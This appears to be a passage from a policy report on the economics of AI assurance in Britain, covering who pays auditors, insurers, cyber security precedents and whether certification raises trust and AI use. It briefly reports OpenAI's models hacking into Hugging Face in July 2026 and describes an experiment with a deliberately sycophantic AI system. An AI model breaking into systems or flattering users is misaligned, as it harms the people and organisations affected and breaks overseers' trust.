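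The interviews suggest that heavy users of AI are not always good customers for assurance firms. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when hardly anyone sold assurance, so they trained their own staff to provide it. They still do most assurance in-house and use outside tools only for a few specialised tasks. The police have less expertise and buy more. For example, they had the National Physical Laboratory test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. The armed forces fall between the two, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" because the Ministry of Defence lacks the people to do all the work.

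Skills shortages therefore create demand for third-party assurance, so a government that trains more of its own staff to test AI may buy less from assurance firms. It will still need some trained staff, because officials who know nothing about AI cannot tell what to buy or judge whether the work is good. One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria, contractors to test against them, and the government to check the result itself or pay another firm to do so. That would keep enough expertise inside government while giving private firms most of the work.

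Karner and colleagues found several reasons why demand for assurance does not become sales:

- Buying is slow. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in defence won't arrive until 2027, and one interviewee said that buying AI models the way the ministry buys tanks would mean getting "one model a decade".
- Contracts are short. A firm may not develop a product for the military if it doesn't know whether the work will continue after a pilot.
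- Secrecy limits competition. Police forces can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to go back to the same few suppliers that have already passed security checks.
- Nobody certifies the providers, so buyers who can't judge quality often adapt their own processes instead.

Better contracts might solve most of these problems, but more grants would not. The defence company QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 military sites under long-term agreements, and in 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £1.5 billion contract for such work, saying that it secured 1,200 jobs. The contract is worth more than 130 times the AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Most of the money has nothing to do with AI, and many of the jobs probably already existed. But a contract lasting several years allows a firm to borrow, hire and build test facilities in a way that a six-month pilot does not.

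Rules that a government sets for its own departments can also help create demand. Interviewees said the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, had helped start conversations about assurance, though they wanted more detail. A policy like this costs much less than a contract, but its effect depends on whether departments have money to act on it.

Purchasing could have a similar role in energy, water and transport. Buckley notes that most operators in these sectors buy AI instead of building it, so the decision to buy is a natural time to ask for evidence. She also recommends evidence that several buyers can reuse. Suppose 20 water companies want the same leak-detection model and each pays £50,000 for a full test, £1 million in all. If they share one full test and each pays £10,000 to check how the model works on its own pipes, the total falls to £250,000. The companies would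 be about as safe as before, but the assurance industry would lose three-quarters of its revenue from this testing, so a government that judged its policy by the industry's size would count the change as a failure.

### Insurers as a source of demand

Insurance could create demand without a law or a government contract. Suppose the hospital faces a 1% chance each year of a £10 million claim because its imaging model misses tumours. The expected cost to an insurer is £100,000 a year. If an audit leads to changes that reduce the chance to 0.6%, the expected cost falls to £60,000, and the insurer can offer audited hospitals a discount of up to £40,000. The full discount would persuade the hospital to buy a £30,000 audit, but it would cover less than half the price of the £100,000 test.

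An insurer has a better reason than a developer to want an honest audit, because it loses money if the auditor misses a fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that insurers could therefore act as private regulators, auditing systems themselves and charging more for unsafe ones, as some insurers already do in cyber security. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more broadly that insurance, auditing and procurement can reduce risks while helping AI to spread.

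Insurers need to know the 1% and the 0.6%, but they have few past claims to learn from, and AI systems are opaque and change often. *Operational Agency* therefore considers accurate pricing nearly impossible at present. Audits could supply some of the missing information, but insurers won't demand audits until they sell the policies. Public testing might help start this process by showing which measurements predict accidents.

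Insurers can also avoid the problem by refusing to cover AI. Brundage (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some have started to exclude harms from AI, and argues that insurers, investors and customers may not create enough demand for audits of the leading developers. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for an audit. The developer then bears the whole loss itself, which may make it more careful, unless the loss would be large enough to bankrupt it before it could pay.

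*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines such extreme losses. It concludes that insurers would do most to make leading developers safer if a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by its customers, covered catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. This is unlikely to happen unless a government makes developers buy the insurance. For hospitals and banks, insurance may become an independent source of demand for assurance, but for the largest AI developers it would probably depend on another legal duty.

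Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that pressure from business customers and insurers could lead developers to accept audits even if no law requires them. The donations show that some people inside the companies want more oversight, but not that the companies will pay for it.

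### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to please whoever hires it. If a developer pays £1 million a year and might stay for five years, a harsh report in the first year puts £4 million of later income at risk. The auditor can keep the customer without lying, by agreeing to leave the system's most dangerous abilities out of the assessment. Readers may then take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system.

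The conflict is worse if the auditor also sells fixes for the problems it finds, because at the next audit it will be judging its own work. Desai says that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is checking. This may be common. The DRCF found that many assurance providers offer solutions for the weaknesses they find, and that larger ones often help customers deal with them. Customers may like buying both services from one firm, and the firm earns more by selling both.

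Desai proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and accept independent reviews of their work. These measures would make a biased audit easier to detect, though the developer would still choose the auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking that choice away. It calls on the US Congress to set up a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use the fees to pay for audits, assigning an auditor to each. In the example above, the auditor's later income would depend on the clearinghouse, so a harsh report would no longer cost it £4 million. The fees would also give new audit firms steady work, which makes this a plan for industry growth as well as more honest audits.

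The clearinghouse is weak because companies can choose not to join. A developer that expects a good report has more reason to join than one that expects a bad one, so the clearinghouse might mostly audit the safest companies. Customers could correct this by treating a missing audit as a bad sign, and a government could refuse to buy from companies that haven't joined. Without such pressure, the clearinghouse would have to keep its audits lenient enough that companies continue to pay, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

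The clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and sees this as a reason for the government to oversee private auditors rather than do all the testing. But a politically controlled clearinghouse could still choose lenient auditors for favoured companies. Random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce this risk, but only if there were enough of them.

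Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with independent managers. The fund would separate the money from any single developer without requiring a new federal body, but it would need clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Both plans would cost taxpayers little if companies pay most of the fees. Public money would matter mainly at the start, when the organisation has to write standards and examine auditors before it has much income.

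### When compliance work is growth and when it is a cost

More compliance work always makes the assurance industry larger, but not necessarily the economy. Suppose a law makes a bank buy a £100,000 audit of its lending model. The GVA of the audit firm and its suppliers rises by £100,000. The audit is a service the bank uses up in production, so the bank's GVA falls by the same amount and total GVA is unchanged. Total GVA rises only if the audit leads to something better, such as fewer bad loans, and it falls if the auditors would otherwise have done more valuable work.

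The same is true on a larger scale. Suppose a law requires 100 hospitals to have the £100,000 test, and that the fee reflects the value of what the auditors could otherwise have done:

| £ million | New audit sales | New benefit to hospitals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each audit is worth £150,000 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Each audit is worth £40,000 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Each is worth £150,000, but half the hospitals already bought one | 5 | 7.5 | +2.5 |

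The assurance industry grows by the same amount whether the law wastes £6 million or gains the country £5 million, so an evaluator can't judge from sales figures whether the duty was worthwhile. They would need to know how often audits found faults, what the organisations did about them, and what the faults would have cost. Some of the benefit may go to patients rather than hospitals, which is a reason to require audits that hospitals wouldn't otherwise buy, even if gross value added falls.

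The costs also weigh more on small companies. A £20,000 audit takes 4% of the revenue of a company that earns £500,000 a year, and 0.002% for one that earns £1 billion. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) points out that small firms often have no lawyers who can tell them what the AI Act requires. If some of these firms give up on a product or never start, growth in the assurance industry will have held back AI start-ups. Desai, whose company would profit from more audits, also warns against making them so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

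A government can reduce the burden of compliance by exempting low-risk systems, letting buyers share test results or encouraging cheaper tools. Tao and colleagues studied 12 automated checkers that claim to help companies find out what the AI Act requires. These tools are a new product that the law helped create, and if they work well, they will save small firms money. But they will also replace some work that consultants would have sold, so policies that make compliance affordable tend to limit how much the assurance industry earns from it.

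Exports are an exception to this trade-off. When a German hospital pays a British auditor to check that it meets a European rule, Britain gets the income and Germany bears the cost. Most of the providers that the DRCF interviewed concentrated on Britain and the EU, and they were giving priority to foreign rules because they weren't yet ready to offer assurance for some of Britain's own digital regulations. British assurance firms may therefore gain from the AI Act even though Britain has no equivalent law, as long as European authorities accept their work. If Britain introduced its own audit requirement, British organisations would pay for the audits, and some of the fees would go to foreign-owned firms.

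## Cyber security as a precedent

Ministers who expect AI assurance to become a large industry often point to cyber security. In 2024 DSIT valued Britain's "mature assurance ecosystem for cyber security" at nearly £4 billion. That figure probably describes the whole cyber security industry in 2019, since an earlier UK government report on AI assurance says the industry was worth nearly £4 billion that year and had 43,000 full-time workers. Many firms in the industry sell products such as firewalls and password systems, which aren't assurance. If DSIT did use the 2019 figure, it's too high for cyber assurance and far too low for the whole industry, whose GVA had reached £7.8 billion by 2024.

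Cyber security is still a useful precedent because the government funded it for years and then hired consultants to evaluate what some of the programmes had achieved.

### Rising revenue and falling investment

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) belongs to a series that began in 2018, so its figures don't cover a full decade. They show fast growth since 2020 in everything except investment:

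| | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,483 | 2,603 | +76% |
| Full-time equivalent jobs | 46,683 | 69,589 | +49% |
| Revenue | £8.9 billion | £14.7 billion | +66% |
| GVA | £4.0 billion | £9.1 billion | +128% |
| Investment raised by dedicated cyber security firms | £821 million | £184 million | −78% |

GVA grew by 17.9% a year, close to the 18.5% that Frontier Economics assumed for AI assurance until 2035. But revenue grew by only 10.7% a year. GVA grew faster because it rose from 45p to 62p per pound of revenue, and that ratio can't keep rising indefinitely. If AI assurance grew at 10.7% a year from £1.01 billion, it would reach about £3.1 billion in 2035, less than half of Frontier Economics' forecast. AI assurance is a younger industry, though, so it may grow faster.

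The number of firms rose by 20% in the last year, partly because the researchers got better at finding them. Employment rose by only 3%, the slowest growth since the series began.

Investment in cyber security firms peaked at just over £1 billion in 2021 and has fallen every year since, although the government kept funding programmes to help firms attract it. Interest rates rose and investment fell across the economy, so the decline doesn't prove that the programmes failed, but it suggests that the state of the economy matters much more to investors than government accelerators do.

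Foreign customers probably account for much of the growth in sales. British cyber security exports rose by £4.5 billion between 2020 and 2024, from £4.1 billion to £8.6 billion, while the industry's revenue rose by £4.4 billion. The two increases come from different studies and can't cover exactly the same firms, but they make it hard to argue that British public spending created most of the demand.

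### What the accelerators added

The National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016 to 2021 came with £1.9 billion of public investment. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 as the public arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives organisations technical advice and helps them deal with attacks. Its effect on the industry is hard to isolate because anyone can use its advice, so there is no obvious comparison group. Accelerators, which train and mentor young companies, are easier to study.

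LORCA, a London accelerator that the government funded from 2018 to 2022, supported 72 firms. They created 865 jobs and raised £210 million, more than five times the target. For the UK government's *Evaluation of the LORCA programme* (2023), the consultancy RSM couldn't find a like-for-like group of firms that hadn't taken part. Participants' fundraising rose more steeply than that of other firms, but LORCA had chosen innovative firms that wanted to grow. Only 24 participants completed RSM's survey, and 13% of them thought LORCA had affected how much investment they received. One participant, the data privacy company Privitar, raised £66 million after joining. If the £210 million includes that sum, nearly a third of the total went to a company that was four years old when LORCA opened.

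RSM also cited government benchmarks, according to which 26% to 46% of the benefits of programmes of this kind would have happened anyway, and targeted support takes 42% of its jobs from other firms. RSM concluded that roughly half of LORCA's benefits might not be additional, but applying both deductions would leave only 31% to 43% of the jobs, or about 270 to 370 of the 865.

The government wanted private funders to take over LORCA, but none did. Some people in the industry told RSM that companies would be less willing to pay for private accelerators after getting the same service free from the government, which would be a form of crowding out. Others thought the private market was still thriving.

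Cyber Runway, which started in 2021, has a better evaluation because KPMG could compare participants with unsuccessful applicants. In DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber Runway programme* (2025), 33% of participating firms had more employees a year after the programme than a year before it, against 5% of unsuccessful applicants. The number of extra jobs per firm depends heavily on the method:

- 0.2, according to participants surveyed at the end of the 2022/23 programme
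- about 1, according to a later survey of participants from all four years, after subtracting displacement
- 1.7, from comparing participants' survey answers with those of unsuccessful applicants
- 2.9, from comparing the two groups' company records for 2022/23.

KPMG concluded that the programme had helped firms grow, but only a little. Even the comparisons with unsuccessful applicants may exaggerate the effect, because the organisers picked firms that seemed more likely to succeed. Howell's method of comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it would reduce this problem, and Cyber Runway already scores its applicants. However, Cyber Runway took only 311 participants in four years, so few firms would be close to the cutoff.

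Participants in Cyber Runway also raised £112 million, about 31 times what the programme cost the government. KPMG couldn't determine how much of this money the programme had attracted.

A third programme, CyberASAP, helps academics turn their research into companies. Its co-director told IT Security Guru (2026) that it had delivered "a near four-to-one return on public funding". DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) reports the ratio as £3.92 of investment in the new companies for each pound of programme spending. This is a leverage ratio, not a return, because the money goes to the companies rather than the taxpayer, and the investors expect to get it back. RSM, which also did this evaluation, estimated from surveys that 70% of the investment was additional. Few participants answered the surveys, and in one, only nine said how much they had raised.

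RSM credits CyberASAP with 76 net jobs and £8.9 million of GVA a year, which it divides by the programme's average annual cost of £1.4 million to get a ratio of more than six to one. But those jobs took eight years of spending to create, and the GVA is about 79p a year for each pound spent over that period. It is also about £117,000 per job, close to the average for the whole industry, although most of the companies have fewer than five employees. The average for cyber security firms with fewer than ten employees is about £57,000. At that rate, the GVA would be £4.3 million a year, or 38p for each pound spent, and the programme could still be worthwhile if the jobs last.

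Together, the three accelerators may have created about 400 to 520 net jobs, or about 2% of the almost 23,000 the industry added between 2020 and 2025. Counting all 865 LORCA jobs would raise this share to about 4%. The programmes were small (CyberASAP has cost less than £10 million and Cyber Runway £3.6 million), so they may have been good value even if they contributed little to the industry's growth.

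The government also spent larger sums on research. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) covers Digital Security by Design, a programme to fix security flaws in computer hardware. It started in 2019 with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. That is about £1.70 of industry money for each pound of public money, but hardware companies would presumably have spent some of it on security anyway.

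### Cyber Essentials

The government has also created demand by requiring suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. The scheme started in 2014 and covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. An organisation answers questions about these protections, and a licensed assessor checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

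The number of Cyber Essentials certificates issued each month rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) found that 35% of users got their first certificate mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common reason. A third of all the contracts that users had signed in the past year required a certificate. This is good evidence that a purchasing rule can make organisations buy assurance, especially since 53% of users had no other outside check on their cyber security.

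It's less clear how much safer the certificate made organisations. The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but they didn't measure either group before certification. Users were more aware of the risks, but they may have been more careful from the start. They also thought they would very likely have put the protections in place without the scheme.

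Insurance data has the same weakness. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister's speech, presents the scheme as proven because certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Careful organisations would probably make fewer claims even without a certificate. The scheme may well account for some of the difference, since its protections are effective. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which these protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested.

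DSIT also says the scheme has contributed to the industry's growth, through more than 340 certification companies and 900 assessors. But the assessors were just over 1% of the industry's workforce, and some would have worked in cyber security anyway. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme issued about 49,000 certificates in the year to March 2025. If the average price were £1,000, a figure made up for illustration, they would have brought in £49 million, or 0.3% of the industry's revenue.

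The indirect effect may be larger. About three-quarters of users took further security measures, some of which they presumably paid for. One small firm said it promoted the certificate to law firms that needed it for legal aid work, then sold them "all the add-ons". Nobody has estimated how much revenue such sales bring in, or how much of it sellers would have earned without the scheme.

### What the industry credits for its growth

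Cyber security firms and investors interviewed by the UK government's researchers mostly attributed demand to attacks and rules. They said the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover had made customers more aware of the danger, and that new security laws were pushing operators of critical infrastructure to spend more. One small firm estimated that 90% of its customers came because a contract required it. The interviewees don't represent the whole industry, but their accounts fit the Cyber Essentials survey.

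The public sector has also become a much bigger customer. It awarded cyber security contracts worth £262 million in 2019 and £1.5 billion in 2025. The increase of over £1.2 billion is about 90 times what CyberASAP and Cyber Runway have cost. But contracts can run for several years, so the £1.5 billion isn't one year's income, and public bodies would have had to buy more security as attacks increased even if they hadn't wanted to support the industry.

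Investors valued the accelerators but complained that government purchasing rules shut out small suppliers. They also said that growing companies struggle to raise large sums in Britain and that the best salespeople often go to the United States. Larger companies buy some of the most promising firms early. For example, Google acquired one of CyberASAP's first companies, so some of the later benefit of British public money may have gone abroad.

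Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* (2025) treats security and growth as a cycle in which better security helps the rest of the economy to grow, and that growth pays for innovation in cyber security. To strengthen the cycle, the plan recommends "stimulating informed demand" and helping firms at every stage to meet it. Stimulating demand makes sense in an industry where several firms name "do nothing" as their main competitor. But because the plan expects cyber security and the wider economy to drive each other, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth came from what the government did.

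### The value of an encryption standard

A public technical body can produce large economic benefits without creating many security firms. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST started an open competition for a new method of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2001 NIST made the winner the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017*, which NIST published in 2018, puts the benefit at about $250 billion. The researchers asked organisations that make or use encryption what costs AES had saved them, then scaled up the answers to the whole American economy.

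The result depends on what companies would have done without AES. NIST didn't invent the winning method, which came from two Belgian cryptographers, and some of the losing methods were also secure. Suppose the benefits were spread evenly over 20 years, at $12.5 billion a year. NIST deserves credit for all $250 billion if companies would never have agreed on a common method, but for only $37.5 billion if they would have agreed on one three years after AES. Survey respondents can't know which would have happened, since they have never had to work without the standard.

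Even the smaller figure far exceeds the cost of a competition. Most of the benefit went to the many organisations that use encryption, not to firms that test it. A public standard for testing AI could likewise save hospitals and banks a lot of money while adding little to the assurance industry's revenue.

### How AI assurance differs

A company usually notices when an attack shuts down its computers, and it bears much of the cost itself. The hospital in the earlier examples may never find out which tumours its imaging model missed, and patients suffer most of the harm, so the hospital has a weaker financial reason to pay for a test. Some AI failures are as visible as a cyber attack, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but most errors in hiring, lending or diagnosis are not. Since many small companies neglect cyber security despite frequent attacks, AI assurance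 firms can expect even more trouble finding customers who buy voluntarily.

Basic cyber security is also easier to check. An assessor can find out whether a company installs its updates, and the same five protections suit a law firm and a builder. Nobody has a similar list that would prevent most AI failures. The hospital's model did much worse on images from the oldest scanner, so a certificate based on its overall score could mislead a hospital that uses such a scanner. A government could certify simpler things, such as whether a company keeps a list of its AI systems and tests them before use, but that certificate would be weaker evidence of safety than Cyber Essentials is of security.

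Rules came earlier in cyber security than in AI. British law already required organisations to protect personal data when Cyber Essentials began, and the government made the certificate a condition of some contracts in the same year. Britain has no general duty to have AI audited, and the EU has postponed its strictest rules. Moving quickly also has drawbacks. The government compared certifying AI assurance firms' test procedures with certifying cyber security products, and ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* warns that certifying the procedures could be expensive for firms and put small ones at a disadvantage.

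The purchasing rule is probably the easiest part of the precedent to copy, because a government can set one for its own suppliers, though it would first need a test worth requiring them to pass.

Cyber security firms are already moving into the AI market. The number offering security for AI systems in Britain rose from 66 to 111 in a year, and one small company went from a single AI job to 14 or 15. The 32 specialists among the 111 had revenue of about £69 million and 417 staff, up from 277 staff at specialist firms the year before. Part of the AI assurance industry may therefore grow out of cyber security, using its existing staff and customers. That would make growth faster, but some of the new AI jobs would be renamed cyber security jobs. About 40% of the 111 firms have their headquarters in the United States, so part of the profit would leave Britain.

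## Whether assurance makes people and firms use more AI

Even if AI assurance grew as fast as cyber security has, it would remain a small part of the economy. Supporters of assurance expect a much larger gain from the hospitals, banks and households that would use more AI if they trusted it. The Federation of American Scientists cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and predicts that low trust will slow the spread of uses that could raise growth. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) similarly argues that companies scare away customers by rushing out untrustworthy models without adequate review.

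For assurance to raise output in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Distrust stops some people or firms from using AI.
2. Assurance makes them trust it more.
3. People who trust AI more also use it more.
4. The extra use raises output.

A weak effect at any step makes the final increase in AI use small. Suppose 10,000 firms don't use AI, and distrust is the main obstacle for 1,000 of them. If 300 of the 1,000 are reassured by assurance and 100 of those buy a system, AI use among the 10,000 firms rises by one percentage point. If each of these three shares were halved, only 12 or 13 firms would buy one.

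### What holds people and firms back

Many people use AI without trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In countries the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen while use had grown.

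ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion. People don't need to trust AI to try a free chatbot. But use might have grown more if they had trusted it, and a count of users doesn't show what they use it for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but would never trust it with a tax return still counts as a weekly user, even though distrust is holding back the more valuable use.

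*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 users of a bird identification app. They considered the app trustworthy, but they still checked its answers before accepting them and decided against using it in some situations where a mistake would be serious. Distrust may therefore limit what people use AI for more than whether they use it at all.

Firms often have more basic reasons than a lack of assurance for not using AI. When the Office for National Statistics asked British firms about 2023, the most common obstacle was difficulty finding a use for AI (39%), followed by cost (21%) and a lack of expertise (16%). An audit removes none of these obstacles, and it adds to the cost. The figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and they may understate distrust, since a firm that doubts AI can handle its invoices may report that it has no use for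 AI. But they give little reason to think that most firms are holding off until AI is certified.

Some buyers avoid AI because the systems aren't good enough. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. It wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. If unreliability is what keeps buyers away, certification can't help, because an honest tester would refuse to certify the system. Safety research could produce a more reliable system, and sales might then rise even if public opinion about AI didn't change.

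### What labels and certificates do to trust

In focus groups for the UK government in 2024, members of the public relied on brands and certification marks more than on detailed evidence. This is reasonable, since few people can interpret an error rate, but a mark could reassure them even if the test behind it was poor. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measurements would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. One thought a central body should issue labels, so that companies couldn't invent their own.

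Experiments have found smaller effects than these comments might suggest. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. They divided the participants into four groups:

- One group had a robo-adviser, which is software that invests on a customer's behalf, with no information about its quality.
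- For another, a reliable agency had certified that the robo-adviser's processes were unbiased.
- A third had a robo-adviser with a mathematical proof that it took the customer's investment preferences into account.
- The last group had a certified human adviser.

The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust or on how much people invested. They mainly affected how well participants thought they understood the adviser. The median investment was higher with the proven robo-adviser, at €65,000 against €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues present this only as a descriptive difference. (They give the inheritance as €10,000, presumably a misprint for €100,000.)

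The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 130 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences between groups of at least about 0.35 standard deviations. It would probably have missed an increase in trust a third that size, which could still matter commercially across millions of customers.

Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. A good track record may therefore persuade people more than a certificate does. If so, a government that wants more people to use AI might achieve more by paying for trials that let people see how well a system works, although a bad result would put them off.

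Tausch and colleagues review earlier research on labels, which had mixed results. One study found that seals on shopping websites raised customers' trust, but two others, including one on AI certification, found that labels had no effect. One possible explanation is that a label can reassure people only if their trust in the seller is below some threshold. If so, a certificate would help an unknown start-up much more than Google.

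Certification could help start-ups without raising the use of AI by much. Suppose ten hospitals buy from a start-up because its system is certified, but eight of them would otherwise have bought a similar system from a large company. The start-up gains ten customers, but only two more hospitals use AI, because the other eight sales displace those of the large company.

Reassuring words can also change how people feel about a system without changing their judgment of what it does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then assessed three situations involving AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't significantly change their judgments of the situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. A car's software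 has no intentions towards its passengers, and a label that suggests it does could increase use without giving people a better idea of the risks.

Warnings have had clearer effects than certificates, at least on what people say. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system designed to be sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a basic label identifying the system as AI, a label disclosing its sycophancy, or a label about the impact this could have. The basic label made no detectable difference, but the two stronger ones did:

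| Outcome, compared with no label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the system | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. A fall of 0.15 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to be of interest, and most of the effects here are below that threshold. The labels also did little to reduce the system's influence on people who took its advice.

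### What people say and what they do

In survey data that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. But in their own experiment, a certificate made almost no difference to how much people invested. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different people and different questions. Still, it is easy to call certification important in a survey, and a customer may forget about it when comparing prices.

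Even the experiment didn't measure real investment, because the inheritance was imaginary. With their own savings at stake, people might look harder for a certificate, or they might ignore it and ask a friend. Likewise, the warning-label experiment asked participants how likely they were to return but didn't count how many did. These studies are therefore better evidence about whether labels change trust than about how trust affects people's use of AI.

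None of the experiments tested organisations, which could react quite differently. A hospital has managers who can read a test report and who may have to defend the purchase if something goes wrong. An audit can be useful to them even if it doesn't change their opinion of the system, because it shows that they took reasonable care. But an organisation with its own experts may prefer to run its own tests, as Britain's intelligence agencies do.

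A supplier could test whether assurance increases AI use by having one product audited and showing the report to a random half of its potential customers. If 20% of firms buy without the report and 25% with it, the trial would need about 1,100 firms in each half to detect the difference reliably. Auditing one product would cost far less than auditing a separate system for each firm. The supplier would also have to track purchases from competitors, since otherwise it would count a customer won from another AI company as a new user of AI.

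### Health care, finance and vehicles

The case for assurance seems stronger where mistakes have serious consequences. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that many participants said they trusted AI less when more was at stake. Average ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, reliability and technical competence were between 2.2 and 2.6 out of 4, and one participant facing a high-stakes decision hoped that a judge would give the AI's advice very little weight. The study predates ChatGPT, but the bird app's users made a similar distinction in 2023.

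A certificate would not necessarily solve the problem. In the experiments with robo-advisers and cars, both high-stakes uses, the labels had little effect on people's decisions or judgments. People may be both more worried and harder to reassure when the stakes are high. A patient who fears a missed tumour may want a doctor to check the scan even if the software is certified.

In some of these industries, certification increases AI use by making sales legal. In the EU, for example, it may be illegal to sell the hospital's imaging model until it passes an outside assessment. If public money pays for more assessors and cuts the wait by six months, hospitals can start using the model that much earlier, even if they trust AI no more than before. The government can reasonably claim credit for the shorter wait, but not for every later sale, because the law created the need for approval.

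Assurance can also make a system cheaper to use. Suppose a hospital has two doctors check every scan because it doesn't know where its imaging model fails. A test then shows that the model is dependable on new scanners but not on the oldest one, so the hospital keeps the second doctor only for scans from that machine. This saves doctors' time, but the saving wouldn't show up in a survey of adoption because the same number of scans still go through the model.

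### Preventing a loss of trust

Safety work might protect the use of AI by preventing an accident that would turn the public against it, even if nobody reads a certificate. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to the US Congress, RAND Corporation head Matheny (2023) warned that a major AI accident could set the United States back, as nuclear accidents reduced acceptance of nuclear power. Brian Jackson of RAND adds that if people think a government has handled an AI incident badly, the backlash could hold back a country's efforts in AI.

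Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that would reduce the value of AI to Britain by £10 billion, and better testing lowers the chance to 1.5%. The expected gain is £50 million a year, less than AISI's planned budget of £60 million. If the possible loss were £100 billion, the gain would be £500 million. Nobody knows how large the loss would be or how much testing reduces the risk, and a government can't learn much from a year without an accident.

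OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company still reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, so an alarming incident doesn't necessarily make people stop using AI. The hack may have slowed growth in users, and an accident that killed people could have a much larger effect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, cites that summer's incidents and growing resistance to data centres. He argues that companies' voluntary promises are only a start, and that real safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

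Opposition to data centres could slow AI's growth by limiting how much computing capacity companies can build, even if most people keep using chatbots. But people may object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices, and testing the models that run there won't change their minds.

### When honest testing reduces use

Honest testing will sometimes show that a system isn't worth using. Suppose 100 hospitals are each considering a different imaging system, and 60 of the systems work well. Without tests, 50 hospitals buy, and they can't tell the good systems from the bad ones. With tests, no hospital buys a bad system, and 45 of the 60 considering a good one buy it.

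| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Good systems in use | 30 | 45 |
| Bad systems in use | 20 | 0 |
| Total in use | 50 | 45 |
| Yearly benefit, if a good system gains £100,000 and a bad one loses £100,000 | £1 million | £4.5 million |

Testing has reduced the use of AI by a tenth but more than quadrupled its benefit. At £10,000 each, the 100 tests cost £1 million, which the hospitals recover in less than four months. If each test cost £100,000, like the thorough test in earlier examples, the hospitals would need almost three years to recover the cost.

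A government that judges assurance by the number of organisations using AI would give testers a reason to be lenient, since every system that fails the tests lowers that number. A better aim is what psychologists who study automation call calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its performance deserves. Without it, people miss the benefits of good systems they trust too little or suffer from the mistakes of bad ones they trust too much.

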